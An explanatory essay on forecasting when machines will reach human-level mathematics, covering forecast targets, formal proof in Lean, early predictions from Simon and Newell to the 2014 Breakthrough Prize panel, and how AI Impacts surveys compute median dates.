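# Forecasting when machines will reach human-level mathematical understanding

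## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is stated

Since 1958, researchers have tried to predict when computers will do mathematics as well as people do. Their predictions range from a few years away to never. In July 2026, two mathematicians who had just won the Fields Medal, perhaps the highest prize in mathematics, gave seemingly opposite answers while in Philadelphia for the International Congress of Mathematicians. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports both. Yu Deng told a press conference that AI would help mathematicians and would not replace them. The next day, Jacob Tsimerman said that AI would "very shortly" be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do".

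Part of the gap is a real disagreement about what machines will be able to do, but the two men also had different achievements in mind. Deng pictured people inventing theories while machines fill in technical details, whereas Tsimerman meant that machines would do all of this work. A machine that could prove any theorem people gave it but never came up with a theory of its own would confirm Deng's forecast and not Tsimerman's. It would also confirm any forecast that claimed only that machines would prove theorems better than people. So a date means little until the forecaster has said what is supposed to happen by then (the target of the forecast) and how to tell whether it has happened.

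### Conjecture, proof and formal proof

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians think is probably true but nobody has proved. A proof is an argument that starts from axioms and earlier theorems and reaches the statement, with each step following from the ones before. Proofs written for people leave out many details that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof spells out every step in a language strict enough for a computer to check.

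The Kepler conjecture has been through all three stages. The philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad reviews its history in *Varieties of mathematical understanding* (2023). In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that equal spheres cannot fill more than about 74% of space, the share they fill when stacked in layers with each layer resting in the hollows of the one below. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. He showed that any counterexample would imply a certain finite arrangement of spheres, then used a computer to list the possible structures and show that none could exist. The written argument ran to about 250 pages, plus the code, which was too much for anyone to check fully by hand in practice. Hales's Flyspeck project completed a formal proof in 2014, sixteen years after the announcement.

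Most mathematics never reaches the formal stage, but it holds up fairly well. Tanya Klowden and Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, admit that mistakes large and small are common in the literature. Experienced readers catch many bad arguments by what Klowden and Tao call smell, before finding the faulty line.

Lean is both a widely used language for formal proofs and the program that checks them. A user writes a statement and its proof in Lean, which accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules of its logic. Mathlib is a shared library of definitions and theorems built by Lean's users, so someone proving a new result about prime numbers doesn't have to define multiplication first. Klowden and Tao estimate that turning an ordinary proof into a formal one takes five to ten times as much effort as writing the ordinary one, though they expect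 AI tools to reduce this.

Lean cannot check that the formal statement is the one its author meant. Klowden and Tao's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. The usual wording assumes that the natural numbers start at 1, but in Lean they start at 0. Someone who forgets to rule out zero has written a false statement, because $0^n + 1^n = 1^n$, and a machine could then produce a valid formal proof that appears to refute Fermat. So a person still has to read the statement and every definition it relies on, even if nobody reads the proof. Klowden and Tao also consider that someone might tamper with a key definition in Mathlib.

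Many of the systems behind the recent forecasts are language models. A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, which its developers tune on a huge body of text until it predicts well what comes next. In a further stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and receives a score for each attempt, and the training software adjusts the values to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. In mathematics, a program can often compute the score by comparing an answer with the known one or by running a proof through Lean. A score computed this way is called a verifiable reward. *Mathematical Understanding* (Avigad 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained its AlphaProof system to write Lean proofs with such rewards, using one model to make up problems and another to solve them. A program that scores the choice of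 a good question or the reason for trying a particular strategy is much harder to write, and Klowden and Tao think these parts of the work are less open to reinforcement learning for that reason.

### Six targets, from contest problems to understanding

The least demanding target is solving competition problems. Someone has already solved these problems, and the solutions are short enough for a gifted teenager to find in a few hours. The standard example is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school students. Avigad, writing in April 2026, treats AI systems as already able to perform at that level.

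The next task is to solve an open problem, a precisely stated question that nobody has answered. Somebody else has posed the question, so the machine does not have to decide whether it is worth asking. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows barely faster than $n$, as $n^{1+o(1)}$, where the $o(1)$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) recounts how an internal OpenAI model refuted this in May 2026. With tools from algebraic number theory, it found arrangements of ever more points in which the number of pairs one unit apart is at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a positive number that stays the same as $n$ grows. Mathematicians then checked the result, digested it and wrote it up.

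Only two months earlier, Klowden and Tao had written that deep conjectures were still out of reach for a completely autonomous AI. Whether the OpenAI result overturned their claim depends on what "deep" and "autonomous" mean. In the sense most useful for forecasting, a machine's work is autonomous if no person gives it mathematical guidance after setting the task, even if people check the result afterwards. A stricter forecaster could also require the machine to establish that its result is correct.

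An autonomous paper of top-journal quality is a harder target, because it requires more than a correct answer. In 2003 Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published a paper in the *Annals of Mathematics* with a simple method for bounding how densely spheres can pack in any dimension. The paper was valuable for its method, which Maryna Viazovska used in 2016 to settle the question in eight dimensions. To meet this target, a machine would have to write a paper that experts rank with work like that. The mathematician Daniel Litt and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu have a bet on papers of about this standard. Someone has to judge whether a paper is good enough, and good referees disagree about quality.

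Solving a famous problem is harder still, because strong mathematicians have already spent decades trying and failed. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. One was the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line in the plane of complex numbers. The position of these points governs how evenly the prime numbers spread out. Success on a famous problem is easier to judge than success on a top-journal paper, because the problem's statement was fixed long ago and there is much less to argue about once a proof exists.

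A forecast can also be about everything that professional mathematicians do. The most important addition here is theory-building, which means inventing the definitions, questions and frameworks that people then use to prove theorems. Peter Scholze's definition of a perfectoid space is an example. Avigad quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying that, over the next ten years, mathematicians used the definition to prove several results whose statements do not mention perfectoid spaces, including some that had been open for decades. When Scholze introduced the definition, a judge would have had little evidence of whether it was any good.

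Theory-building is also hard to see from outside, because credit goes to theorems. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes the theorem he ranks as his second best. He knew it was true as soon as he thought of it, and the proof took a few pages. The hard part was sensing that something like it should hold and finding definitions that let him state it easily. If that is typical of good theory, a machine's record on problems that other people have posed is weak evidence about its ability to build theories. When the same newsletter put the objection to Tsimerman, he replied that people had said similar things about contest problems and then about research.

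The last target is mathematical understanding, a grasp of why a result holds and what one can do with it. In 1990, Don Zagier published an elementary, one-sentence proof that every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 is a sum of two squares (for instance, 13 = 4 + 9). Gupta and Pruthi (2025) write in *Beyond World Models* that many mathematicians can easily verify this proof but still struggle to understand it. A machine could likewise verify a proof without understanding it.

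Machines could reach these targets out of order. Tao warned in Philadelphia that mathematics was very close to having a major result that a machine had proved and verified but no human could explain. Such a result would meet the famous-problem target, or nearly meet it, without improving anyone's understanding.

### Two accounts of understanding

Henri Poincaré observed in 1908 that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Philosophers of mathematics have tried to identify what these people lack, and one answer is a set of abilities.

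*Understanding in Mathematics* (Hamami and Morris, 2023) proves that $n^2 + 3n$ is even for every integer $n$. If $n = 2k$, the expression equals $2(2k^2 + 3k)$, and if $n = 2k + 1$, it equals $2(2k^2 + 5k + 2)$. Anyone with school algebra can check both lines, but a reader who understands the proof can also explain why it treats even and odd numbers separately. She can shorten it by writing $n^2 + 3n$ as $n(n+3)$ and noticing that $n$ and $n+3$ are never both odd. The short version also works with any odd number in place of 3, and she can adapt it to other expressions that factor.

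Avigad has argued for about two decades that understanding mathematics means having abilities like these. In his 2026 chapter, understanding a proof includes being able to justify each inference and to discover the proof and others like it. Gupta and Pruthi quote other abilities from his 2008 list, including giving a high-level outline, distinguishing the key steps from the routine ones, and explaining why a step was natural to try. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove (2021) similarly hold that crediting someone with understanding means crediting them with a particular set of relevant abilities. Hamami and Morris argue more specifically that a person understands a proof when she can reconstruct the plan behind it, which means tracing how the author broke the goal into smaller goals and reproducing the reasoning behind each of those choices.

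The ability account does not restrict understanding to people. Avigad says that a theory of understanding can leave aside whether a brain, an algorithm, a neural network or a whole community implements the abilities, so an examiner can test a machine for them one at a time. The drawback is that the list of abilities has no natural end. Avigad accepts that talk of understanding a concept is vague and depends on context, and thinks that we make it precise by naming the abilities we have in mind. Two forecasters who name different abilities are therefore forecasting different things, even if both use the word "understanding". Avigad also wants an account of abilities to explain performance, partly by describing the representations a reasoner works with, and a test score alone does not do that.

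William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, argued in his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* that mathematicians find ways for people to understand and think about mathematics. "What we are producing is human understanding," he wrote. He thought that this understanding exists in the minds and social life of the community working on a topic, and that written documents only support it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved the four-colour theorem with a massive computation, and Thurston thought their proof caused controversy because people wanted one that a human could understand, even though few doubted the theorem.

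Thurston's main evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and his papers assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it, because they thought he was solving all its problems. He did not believe the field had run out of them. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he instead sent informal notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people.

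Thurston's essay is one man's memory of his own field, and he was also defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had complained in print that he never fully published the proof of one of his major results, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote the essay often forget this. Jaffe and Quinn's reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, objected that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's power should be careful about generalising from what had worked for him. That is a fair objection to his advice about rigour, but a weaker one to the claim that a theorem nobody can follow leaves mathematics lacking something. Bessis traces Thurston's best-known line on the subject, that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", to an answer he gave a student on the website MathOverflow two years before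 his death; it does not appear in the essay.

The choice of account changes what a forecaster is predicting. On the ability account, a machine that did everything professional mathematicians do would already understand mathematics, or come very close, because the relevant abilities are part of the job. On Thurston's account, a machine cannot meet the target by itself, because even if it proved every open conjecture, people would still have to understand the ideas.

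The two accounts differ on Erdős Problem 1196, a case described in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). In the spring of 2026, Liam Price obtained a solution by working with a model. Nat Sothanaphan and Jared Lichtman interpreted it and made it readable. Eight people, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, then expanded it into a paper whose key idea also gives a cleaner proof of another Erdős conjecture. Someone who holds the ability account would want to know whether the model could have done the rewriting and found the second application unaided. For Thurston, the understanding would have come with the readable version, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

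### Dates, probabilities and odds

A careful forecast gives probabilities. Suppose a forecaster thinks a target has a 20% chance of being met by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2033 and a 75% chance by the end of 2050, with a 15% chance that it is never met. Her median date is 2033, because she thinks the target is as likely as not to have been met by then. She is not predicting that it will be met in that year, and 2029 or 2045 would also be consistent with her forecast. She can't give an average date, because her forecast includes the possibility of "never".

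Another forecaster could share her median but give only a 2% chance by 2028. The median hides that difference, which would matter a good deal to a student choosing a career or a government planning for the next two years. In a survey, the group's median is the answer of the person in the middle, and it can look quite settled even when everyone in the group is very unsure.

A conditional forecast gives a probability assuming that some condition holds. For example, a forecaster might say that if machines meet a target before 2100, the median date for meeting it is 2060. To convert this to an unconditional forecast, the reader also needs the probability of the condition. If the forecaster gives a 60% chance that machines will meet the target before 2100, the probability that they meet it by 2060 is half of that, or 30%. Quoting the 2060 median without the condition overstates that probability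 as 50%.

Bets are stated as odds. At 3:1 against an event, the person who backs it stakes $1 and wins $3 if it happens. If the event has probability $p$, the backer breaks even on average when $3p = 1 - p$, which gives $p = 1/4$. Odds of 3:1 against therefore correspond to a probability of 25%, and in general odds of $a$:$b$ against correspond to $b/(a+b)$. Both sides accepted the odds, but neither need believe that exact probability. For example, someone who thinks the chance is 40% will gladly back the event at 3:1, and someone who thinks it is 10% will take the other side. Small bets between friends are even weaker evidence of what the bettors believe, since people also bet for fun or to make a point.

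A forecast also needs a resolution rule, which specifies the test that decides whether it came true and who judges the result. First Proof, a trial from February 2026, shows how much the details of the rule can matter. Eleven mathematicians released ten research-level questions to find out whether AI systems could solve them autonomously, and Bessis quotes Litt's estimate that between six and eight were solved correctly. That figure pools every team's attempts, so it can't settle a forecast that a single system would solve six. Few of the systems worked without human help, so a rule that required autonomy would lower the count. The attempts also included a great deal of wrong material, some of it presented as formalised in Lean. OpenAI could not tell which of its own solutions were correct, and outside mathematicians, including Litt, did part of the checking without pay.

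## Early predictions, 1958 to 2015

### Simon and Newell's ten years

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that within the next ten years "a digital computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a message to a mailing list, reproduces other predictions from the speech, including that a computer would be world chess champion within the same ten years.

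Their main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program that Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw had written in 1955 and 1956. It proved theorems of propositional logic, the part of logic that deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if... then". The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked backwards from the statement it had to prove. To prove $B$, it could search the axioms and earlier theorems for one of the form "if $A$ then $B$", then take $A$ as its new goal. To prove "if $A$ then $C$", it could look for a theorem "if $A$ then $B$" and try to prove "if $B$ then $C$". It finished when a goal matched a known theorem after a substitution of symbols.

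Newell, Shaw and Simon gave the Logic Theorist 52 theorems, and it proved 38. The logician Hao Wang (1960) repeats their report that the program took 12 minutes to prove that if "$p$ or $q$" is false then $p$ is false, and failed after 23 minutes to prove that one can move the brackets in "$p$ or ($q$ or $r$)". In most of the 14 failures the program ran out of time or memory, but its makers knew it could never prove one of the theorems and suspected the same of another. For one theorem it found a more elegant proof than Whitehead and Russell's. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, Newell, Shaw and Simon submitted a short article with the program as a co-author, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* was evidently unwilling to publish it.

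In forecasting important new mathematics, Simon and Newell cared more about how the program had found its proofs than about the thirty-eight small exercises in logic it had solved. It used heuristics, rules of thumb that cut down a search without guaranteeing success, and they believed that people solve problems in much the same way. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory that would predict how well a person does on a task and explain how the person does it. If a program could be such a theory, then an unproved theorem differed from one of Russell's mainly in how much search and knowledge it needed, and programs would have more of both. According to the speech, there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create".

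Wang showed that the 38 proofs revealed little about the power of heuristics. One summer he wrote three programs for an IBM 704, and the first proved all of the more than 200 theorems in the first five chapters of *Principia* in about 37 minutes, most of it spent on input and output. Instead of imitating people, it used a decision procedure, a mechanical method that always determines whether a statement in propositional logic is a theorem. Simon and Newell were therefore extrapolating from a subject that did not require heuristics. Mathematics as a whole has no decision procedure, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had shown in 1936, so Wang's success did not extend to research either.

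Other observers were more careful. Fortune (1958) reported that computers had contributed little to pure mathematics and called it possible that one would "someday" discover and prove a new theorem. It gave no date and did not specify that the theorem would be important. Simon later wrote in *Allen Newell*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, that after the first burst of activity Newell turned increasingly to the limitations and inflexibilities of these early programs.

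### "Important" and "discover"

The ten years ended in November 1967 without an important machine-made theorem. The closest candidate was probably a lemma about lattices, a kind of algebraic structure, which an interactive program called SAM contributed in the 1960s with human guidance. The lemma answered a minor open question.

The four-colour theorem is a significant result. Francis Guthrie noticed in 1852, while colouring a map of the counties of England, that four colours were enough to keep neighbouring counties different. The general result is simple to state but went unproved for a century and a quarter, as Thomas notes in *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*. Appel and Haken's 1976 proof considers the smallest map that would need five colours, if there were one. They drew up a list of small arrangements of regions and showed that any such map must contain at least one of them. A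 computer then checked that each arrangement was reducible, which means that no smallest counterexample can contain it. There is therefore no smallest counterexample, and so no counterexample at all. Sources differ on the length of the list. SciLogs' *The future role of computers in mathematics* gives 1,936 arrangements, and Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, gives 1,834.

The four-color theorem was important and its proof was new, but the computer discovered very little. Guthrie had supplied the statement, and Appel and Haken had supplied the strategy. The machine worked through cases that no person could have checked by hand, and many mathematicians disliked the proof for that reason. SciLogs quotes Michael Atiyah, who found it unsatisfactory to rely on an unintelligible computer proof, and Cédric Villani, who thought such a proof could be "part of the game". Georges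 Gonthier later removed the remaining doubts about correctness with a formal proof, but the search for a better argument continued. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes one that has given mathematicians new insights into graphs, the networks of points and lines used to represent maps.

The Robbins conjecture is a better fit for the word "prove". In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of the same "and", "or" and "not" that the Logic Theorist had worked with. Two of the equations say that the order and grouping of terms in a sum make no difference. If $+$ stands for "or" and $n(x)$ for "not $x$", the third is

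$$n\bigl(n(x+y)+n(x+n(y))\bigr)=x.$$

Every Boolean algebra satisfies all three. The open question was whether everything that satisfies them is a Boolean algebra, and Alfred Tarski was among the logicians who failed to settle it. In October 1996 William McCune, at Argonne National Laboratory, ran a program called EQP on the problem for about eight days, and it found a proof. EQP repeatedly derived new equations from old ones and used rules to discard the unpromising ones. Steve Winker had already shown that deriving a certain simpler condition would be enough. EQP supplied the missing argument, which people had been seeking for about sixty years, and the result was short enough for mathematicians to check by hand.

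This time the theorem's importance is in doubt, because specialists in logic and algebra cared about the Robbins conjecture but not much else in mathematics depended on it. EQP also did not formulate the conjecture, so its proof does not fulfill the prediction if "discover" includes coming up with the statement.

Some programs do come up with statements. Colton (2007) assessed both theorem provers and programs that form theories against Simon and Newell's prediction, and first had to discuss what counts as knowledge in pure mathematics. His own program, HR, invented concepts and made conjectures about them. One concept was a number that is divisible by how many divisors it has, such as 12, which has six. It turned out that two mathematicians had defined these numbers a few years earlier. HR had a fair claim to discovery in the sense that EQP lacked, but its theorems were hardly important.

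How late the prediction came true depends on what counts as fulfilling it. If people and a machine can share the credit for an important theorem, it came true in 1976, about nine years late. If the machine must find the proof itself but the theorem can be less important, it came true with Robbins, 29 years late. OpenAI's refutation of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026 has a stronger claim than either, because the conjecture was well known and the model found a construction that Erdős had not expected to exist. That would make the prediction 58 years late. None of these results would count if the machine must also choose the question.

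### Gowers's conversation with a program

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, gave a much longer timeline. In his essay *Rough Structure and Classification* (2000), he predicted that during the twenty-first century computers would become good enough at proving theorems to transform research in pure mathematics.

Gowers described this as a gradual change, starting with better databases, such as a semi-intelligent version of MathSciNet, the standard index of the mathematical literature. The next step would be a program that a mathematician could talk to, and he wrote out a sample conversation. The mathematician asks whether a set containing a fixed share of the numbers from 1 to $N$ must contain three evenly spaced numbers once $N$ is large enough. The program answers yes, because the spacing could be zero. When the mathematician rules that out, it suggests an induction that doesn't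 help, then produces examples on request. (Klaus Roth proved the statement in 1953.) The program only uses standard tricks and tries the obvious things first, but that would already save a mathematician a good deal of time.

Gowers expected a golden age at this stage, with machines doing the duller parts of the work and people doing the rest. He also expected it to be short, since he saw no obvious reason for programs to stop there. Eventually, he thought, mathematicians would operate the theorem-proving machines and look for interesting uses for them. He accepted that this would hardly be pure mathematics as people knew it.

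Gowers based this forecast more on how mathematicians work than on the programs that existed in 2000, which gave it little support. If many of the steps in finding a proof are fairly standard responses to a type of problem, a programmer might be able to write them down. A similar idea was behind the Logic Theorist. As a student, Newell had taken every class taught by George Pólya, the mathematician best known for his book on problem-solving heuristics, although Newell thought any influence on his early programs was implicit. Gowers later worked with Mohan Ganesalingam on a program that proved simple theorems in human-style steps.

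Some mathematicians took the forecast as a threat. The pseudonymous blog post *The Politics of Timothy Gowers. 2* (2012) accused Gowers of advocating the elimination of mathematics as a significant human activity, though it conceded that he thought this was at least decades and perhaps a century away. In a later talk, included in G-Research's *An interview with Sir Timothy Gowers*, Gowers said the timescale was very uncertain, with estimates ranging from 10 to 200 years.

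The intelligent database has more or less arrived. Tao said in a conversation published by OpenAI in March 2026 that he found AI better than traditional methods for searching the literature, and that he also asks it to attempt proofs. The conversational program has arrived too, and anyone who has used a language model for mathematics will recognise the unhelpful induction. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) puts the tipping point in July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone then began to experiment with them. By that account, everyday use came about 25 years after the essay.

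It is harder to say whether this is Gowers's golden age. The division of labour looks roughly as he predicted. The Stanford Daily's *'Like space aliens landing'* reports a rough consensus at a symposium that defining the right concepts, understanding why a proof works and deciding which questions matter were still human tasks. But Gowers imagined people guiding the machine through the interesting parts of a proof, and in the unit-distance case the model did the interesting part alone. Tao also disagrees with him about how long the collaboration will last. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Tao expected combinations of people and AI to dominate mathematics for a lot longer.

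Gowers predicted that mathematical research would be transformed by the end of the century, but he didn't specify how much change would count. In a panel discussion that Quanta Magazine published in September 2026, a host called the arrival of AI in mathematics a historic moment, after three or four thousand years of people doing the subject on their own. Someone applying a loose standard could already say that Gowers was right, though a stricter standard could require machines to have replaced most of what mathematicians do.

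### The 2015 panel

The panel is named after the 2015 Breakthrough Prize Symposium, but Breakthrough Prize's *2015 Math Panel with Donaldson, Kontsevich, Lurie, Tao, Taylor, Milner* (2016) dates the event to 10 November 2014. Yuri Milner, the investor who co-founded the prizes, questioned Simon Donaldson, Maxim Kontsevich, Jacob Lurie, Terence Tao and Richard Taylor, who had each just won $3 million.

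Milner asked whether computers would surpass humans in mathematics in 100 or 1,000 years, as they had in chess. *Big Bucks for Big Breakthroughs* contains an attendee's notes on the answers, with a warning that some attributions may be wrong. Lurie thought 1,000 years was too far ahead to predict reliably. Tao agreed that computers would become more powerful, but he expected people to keep doing much of mathematics with computers, which would search by brute force while mathematicians fleshed out the results. Taylor suggested that a better question was whether a computer would win a Fields Medal, and Kontsevich thought one would.

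Kontsevich was also the only panellist who found human-level machine mathematics plausible within their lifetimes, although he was not sure that building it was a good idea. He was 50 at the time, so his forecast runs to around the middle of this century. He supported it partly by citing an estimate by Andrei Kolmogorov, the Soviet mathematician who founded modern probability theory. *Kolmogorov's AI Forecast* quotes Kontsevich as saying that Kolmogorov had counted neurons and connections, imagined a head of about one cubic metre, and concluded that mathematics would be extinct in 100 years. Kontsevich admitted that the estimate might be crazy. The person who posted the quotation could not find a source for it, and it is unclear from the remark whether machines would end mathematics or people would reach the limit of what a head can hold. Since Kolmogorov died in 1987, his 100 years would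 end by 2087.

One objection on the panel was that chess computers are not very intelligent, because they win by checking an enormous number of combinations. This was a reasonable description of chess programs in 2014, and inventing a new theory does not look much like checking combinations, but it was a weaker reason to doubt computers in general. Sixteen months after the panel, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by combining search with neural networks that had learned which moves and positions were promising.

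The journalist Kevin Hartnett writes in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that Tao's forecast about how people would work met with the most incredulity, more than Kontsevich's answer. Tao predicted that hundreds of mathematicians might collaborate on one project and that computers might check the result. Mathematicians might write papers in a language that software would turn into a formal proof, and "every so often you'll get a compilation error" when the computer could not follow a step.

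Tao was extending the Polymath Project, in which he had taken part. Gowers started it in 2009 to let anyone help solve a research problem in the comments on a blog. Dozens of people proved a sharper version of a theorem about patterns in coloured grids, but a moderator had to check every contribution, which limited how far the method could grow. Proof-checking software could remove that limit if it were not so slow to use. On the same panel, Lurie complained that formalising a proof took 100 times as long as writing it down, and he wondered whether computer-verified proofs might be widespread in 25 years. In 2026 Klowden and Tao estimated that formalising a proof took only five to ten times the effort. Tao has also told the research organisation Epoch AI in an interview that the ability to formalise statements could be useful in developing proofs within around five years.

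Tao's first attempt to formalise a proof in Lean, which he began in October 2023, took nearly a month. The proof was ten pages long, and he had expected to need a week. Days later he, Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners released a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets of numbers whose pairwise sums often coincide. Tao asked for volunteers to formalise it on 13 November, and by 28 November he worried that he had more volunteers than work. One of them completed a new task 46 minutes after he posted it. He then began a larger project on 4,694 algebraic laws and the 22 million possible implications between them.

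These projects look much like what Tao described in 2014. It is less certain how far they generalise, because few other mathematicians could attract so many volunteers. Johan Commelin, the director of the Mathlib initiative, made this point at the time and added that young mathematicians got little credit for such work when applying for jobs.

### Methods of the day, and no referee

All these forecasters began with a method they knew. Simon and Newell started from heuristic search in a small area of logic, Gowers from databases and the habits of working mathematicians, and Tao from Polymath and proof checkers. Kontsevich's borrowed estimate is a partial exception, since counting neurons requires no view about how a machine would work, though it relies heavily on the assumption that brain size is what matters. None of them described anything like a language model that learns from verifiable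 rewards. Gowers still came close to describing what using one would be like, which suggests that a forecaster can predict the result correctly despite getting the method wrong. Proof checkers also became useful for training systems like AlphaProof, a use Tao did not mention on the panel.

Simon and Newell, Gowers, and Kontsevich did not state how to judge whether their predictions about mathematics had come true. The chess prediction in Simon's speech was easier to judge because chess has fixed rules and a reigning champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people could agree that a computer had reached the top of the game, some thirty years late. Mathematics has no such clear test. For their prediction about an important theorem, Simon and Newell would have had to specify who decides what is important and how much help a machine may have. Gowers would have needed a measure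 of how far research had changed, and Kontsevich a test of human-level work.

Of the early predictions, Taylor's question about the Fields Medal comes closest to a rule for deciding whether machines have reached human level, because the medal committee would be the judge. But the medal is for mathematicians under 40, so the committee could reject a computer without considering its mathematics.

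## Surveys of researchers

Simon, Gowers and Kontsevich each chose and worded their own target. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, instead surveyed large numbers of people who publish on machine learning. Katja Grace led all four surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and kept most of the wording the same, so changes in the answers mostly reflect changes in what researchers expect.

### The mathematical tasks

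*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 wave. The researchers wrote to 1,634 people who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do tasks from a list of 32, with each task given to a random subset of them. One task was to "perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition", a yearly contest for North American undergraduates. Forty-five people answered, and their combined median estimate was 33.8 years, or about 2050.

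The other mathematical task was to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today". The machine also had to come up with the theorems. Thirty-one people answered, with a combined median of 43.4 years, or about 2059. The two mathematical tasks had the latest dates on the list, although writing a New York Times bestseller, at 33 years, was close to the Putnam.

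*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 wave, in which 2,778 researchers took part after being invited because they had published in one of six conferences and journals. Each considered four of 39 tasks, which gave about 250 estimates per task. A new mathematical task required a machine to take "a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and "solve one without more input from humans".

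| Task | 2016 wave | 2023 wave |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 33.8 years (about 2050), 45 answers | within ten years (by 2033), about 250 answers |
| Routinely prove top-journal theorems, and choose them | 43.4 years (about 2059), 31 answers | 22 years (2045), about 250 answers |
| Solve a long-standing problem from a list | not on the questionnaire | 27 years (2050), about 250 answers |

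The dates are for when a task becomes feasible, which in 2023 meant that "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. A task can therefore become feasible before any machine has done it, so a successful demonstration only gives the latest possible date. The wording also doesn't specify who decides what a top journal would accept, or how often a machine must succeed for "routinely" to apply.

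AI Impacts ran the fourth wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article, reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 went into the analysis. The article gives new forecast dates for machines doing every kind of work but none for the mathematical tasks.

### From answers to a median date

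AI Impacts asks half its respondents how many years it will be until a task has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. It asks the other half how likely the task is to be feasible after a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Either way, each person provides three points on a curve that shows how their probability rises over time. The median that AI Impacts reports is not the middle person's answer.

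The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's points, using a standard family called gamma distributions. They enter "never" as 100 million years. Then they average all the curves. If $F_i(t)$ is person $i$'s probability that the task is feasible within $t$ years, the curve for a group of $N$ people is

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t),$$

and the published median is the time at which $F(t)$ reaches one half.

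Suppose three researchers have personal medians $m_i$ of 10, 20 and 100 years, and each forecast follows the simplest gamma curve, $F_i(t)=1-2^{-t/m_i}$. The middle answer is 20 years, but the average of the three curves takes about 23 years to reach 50%. If the most sceptical researcher says 1,000 years instead of 100, the middle answer stays at 20 and the averaged curve takes about 28. A few strong sceptics can therefore delay the published date, although in this example even an answer of "never" would delay it only to about 29 years.

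Fixed-probability questions produce much earlier dates than fixed-year questions, although both sample the same curve and should give the same answers. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 when machines would do every task better than people, the median was 17 years with fixed probabilities and 34 years with fixed years. In 2016 they also found that the fixed-probability form shortened a respondent's median by about 29%, after adjusting for region, seniority and other characteristics.

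Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. In 2016 the form affected answers to all the date questions, including the mathematical ones. The 22-year estimate for top-journal theorems therefore combines the answers of two groups, which may have been quite different. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces a later analysis by Tom Adamczewski, with open code that lets others process the 2023 answers differently.

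### Every task or every occupation

The strongest evidence that wording affects the dates researchers give comes from two questions about machines outperforming people at everything. AI Impacts asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence, which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked others about full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about feasibility, and AI Impacts told both groups to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

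| Wave | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

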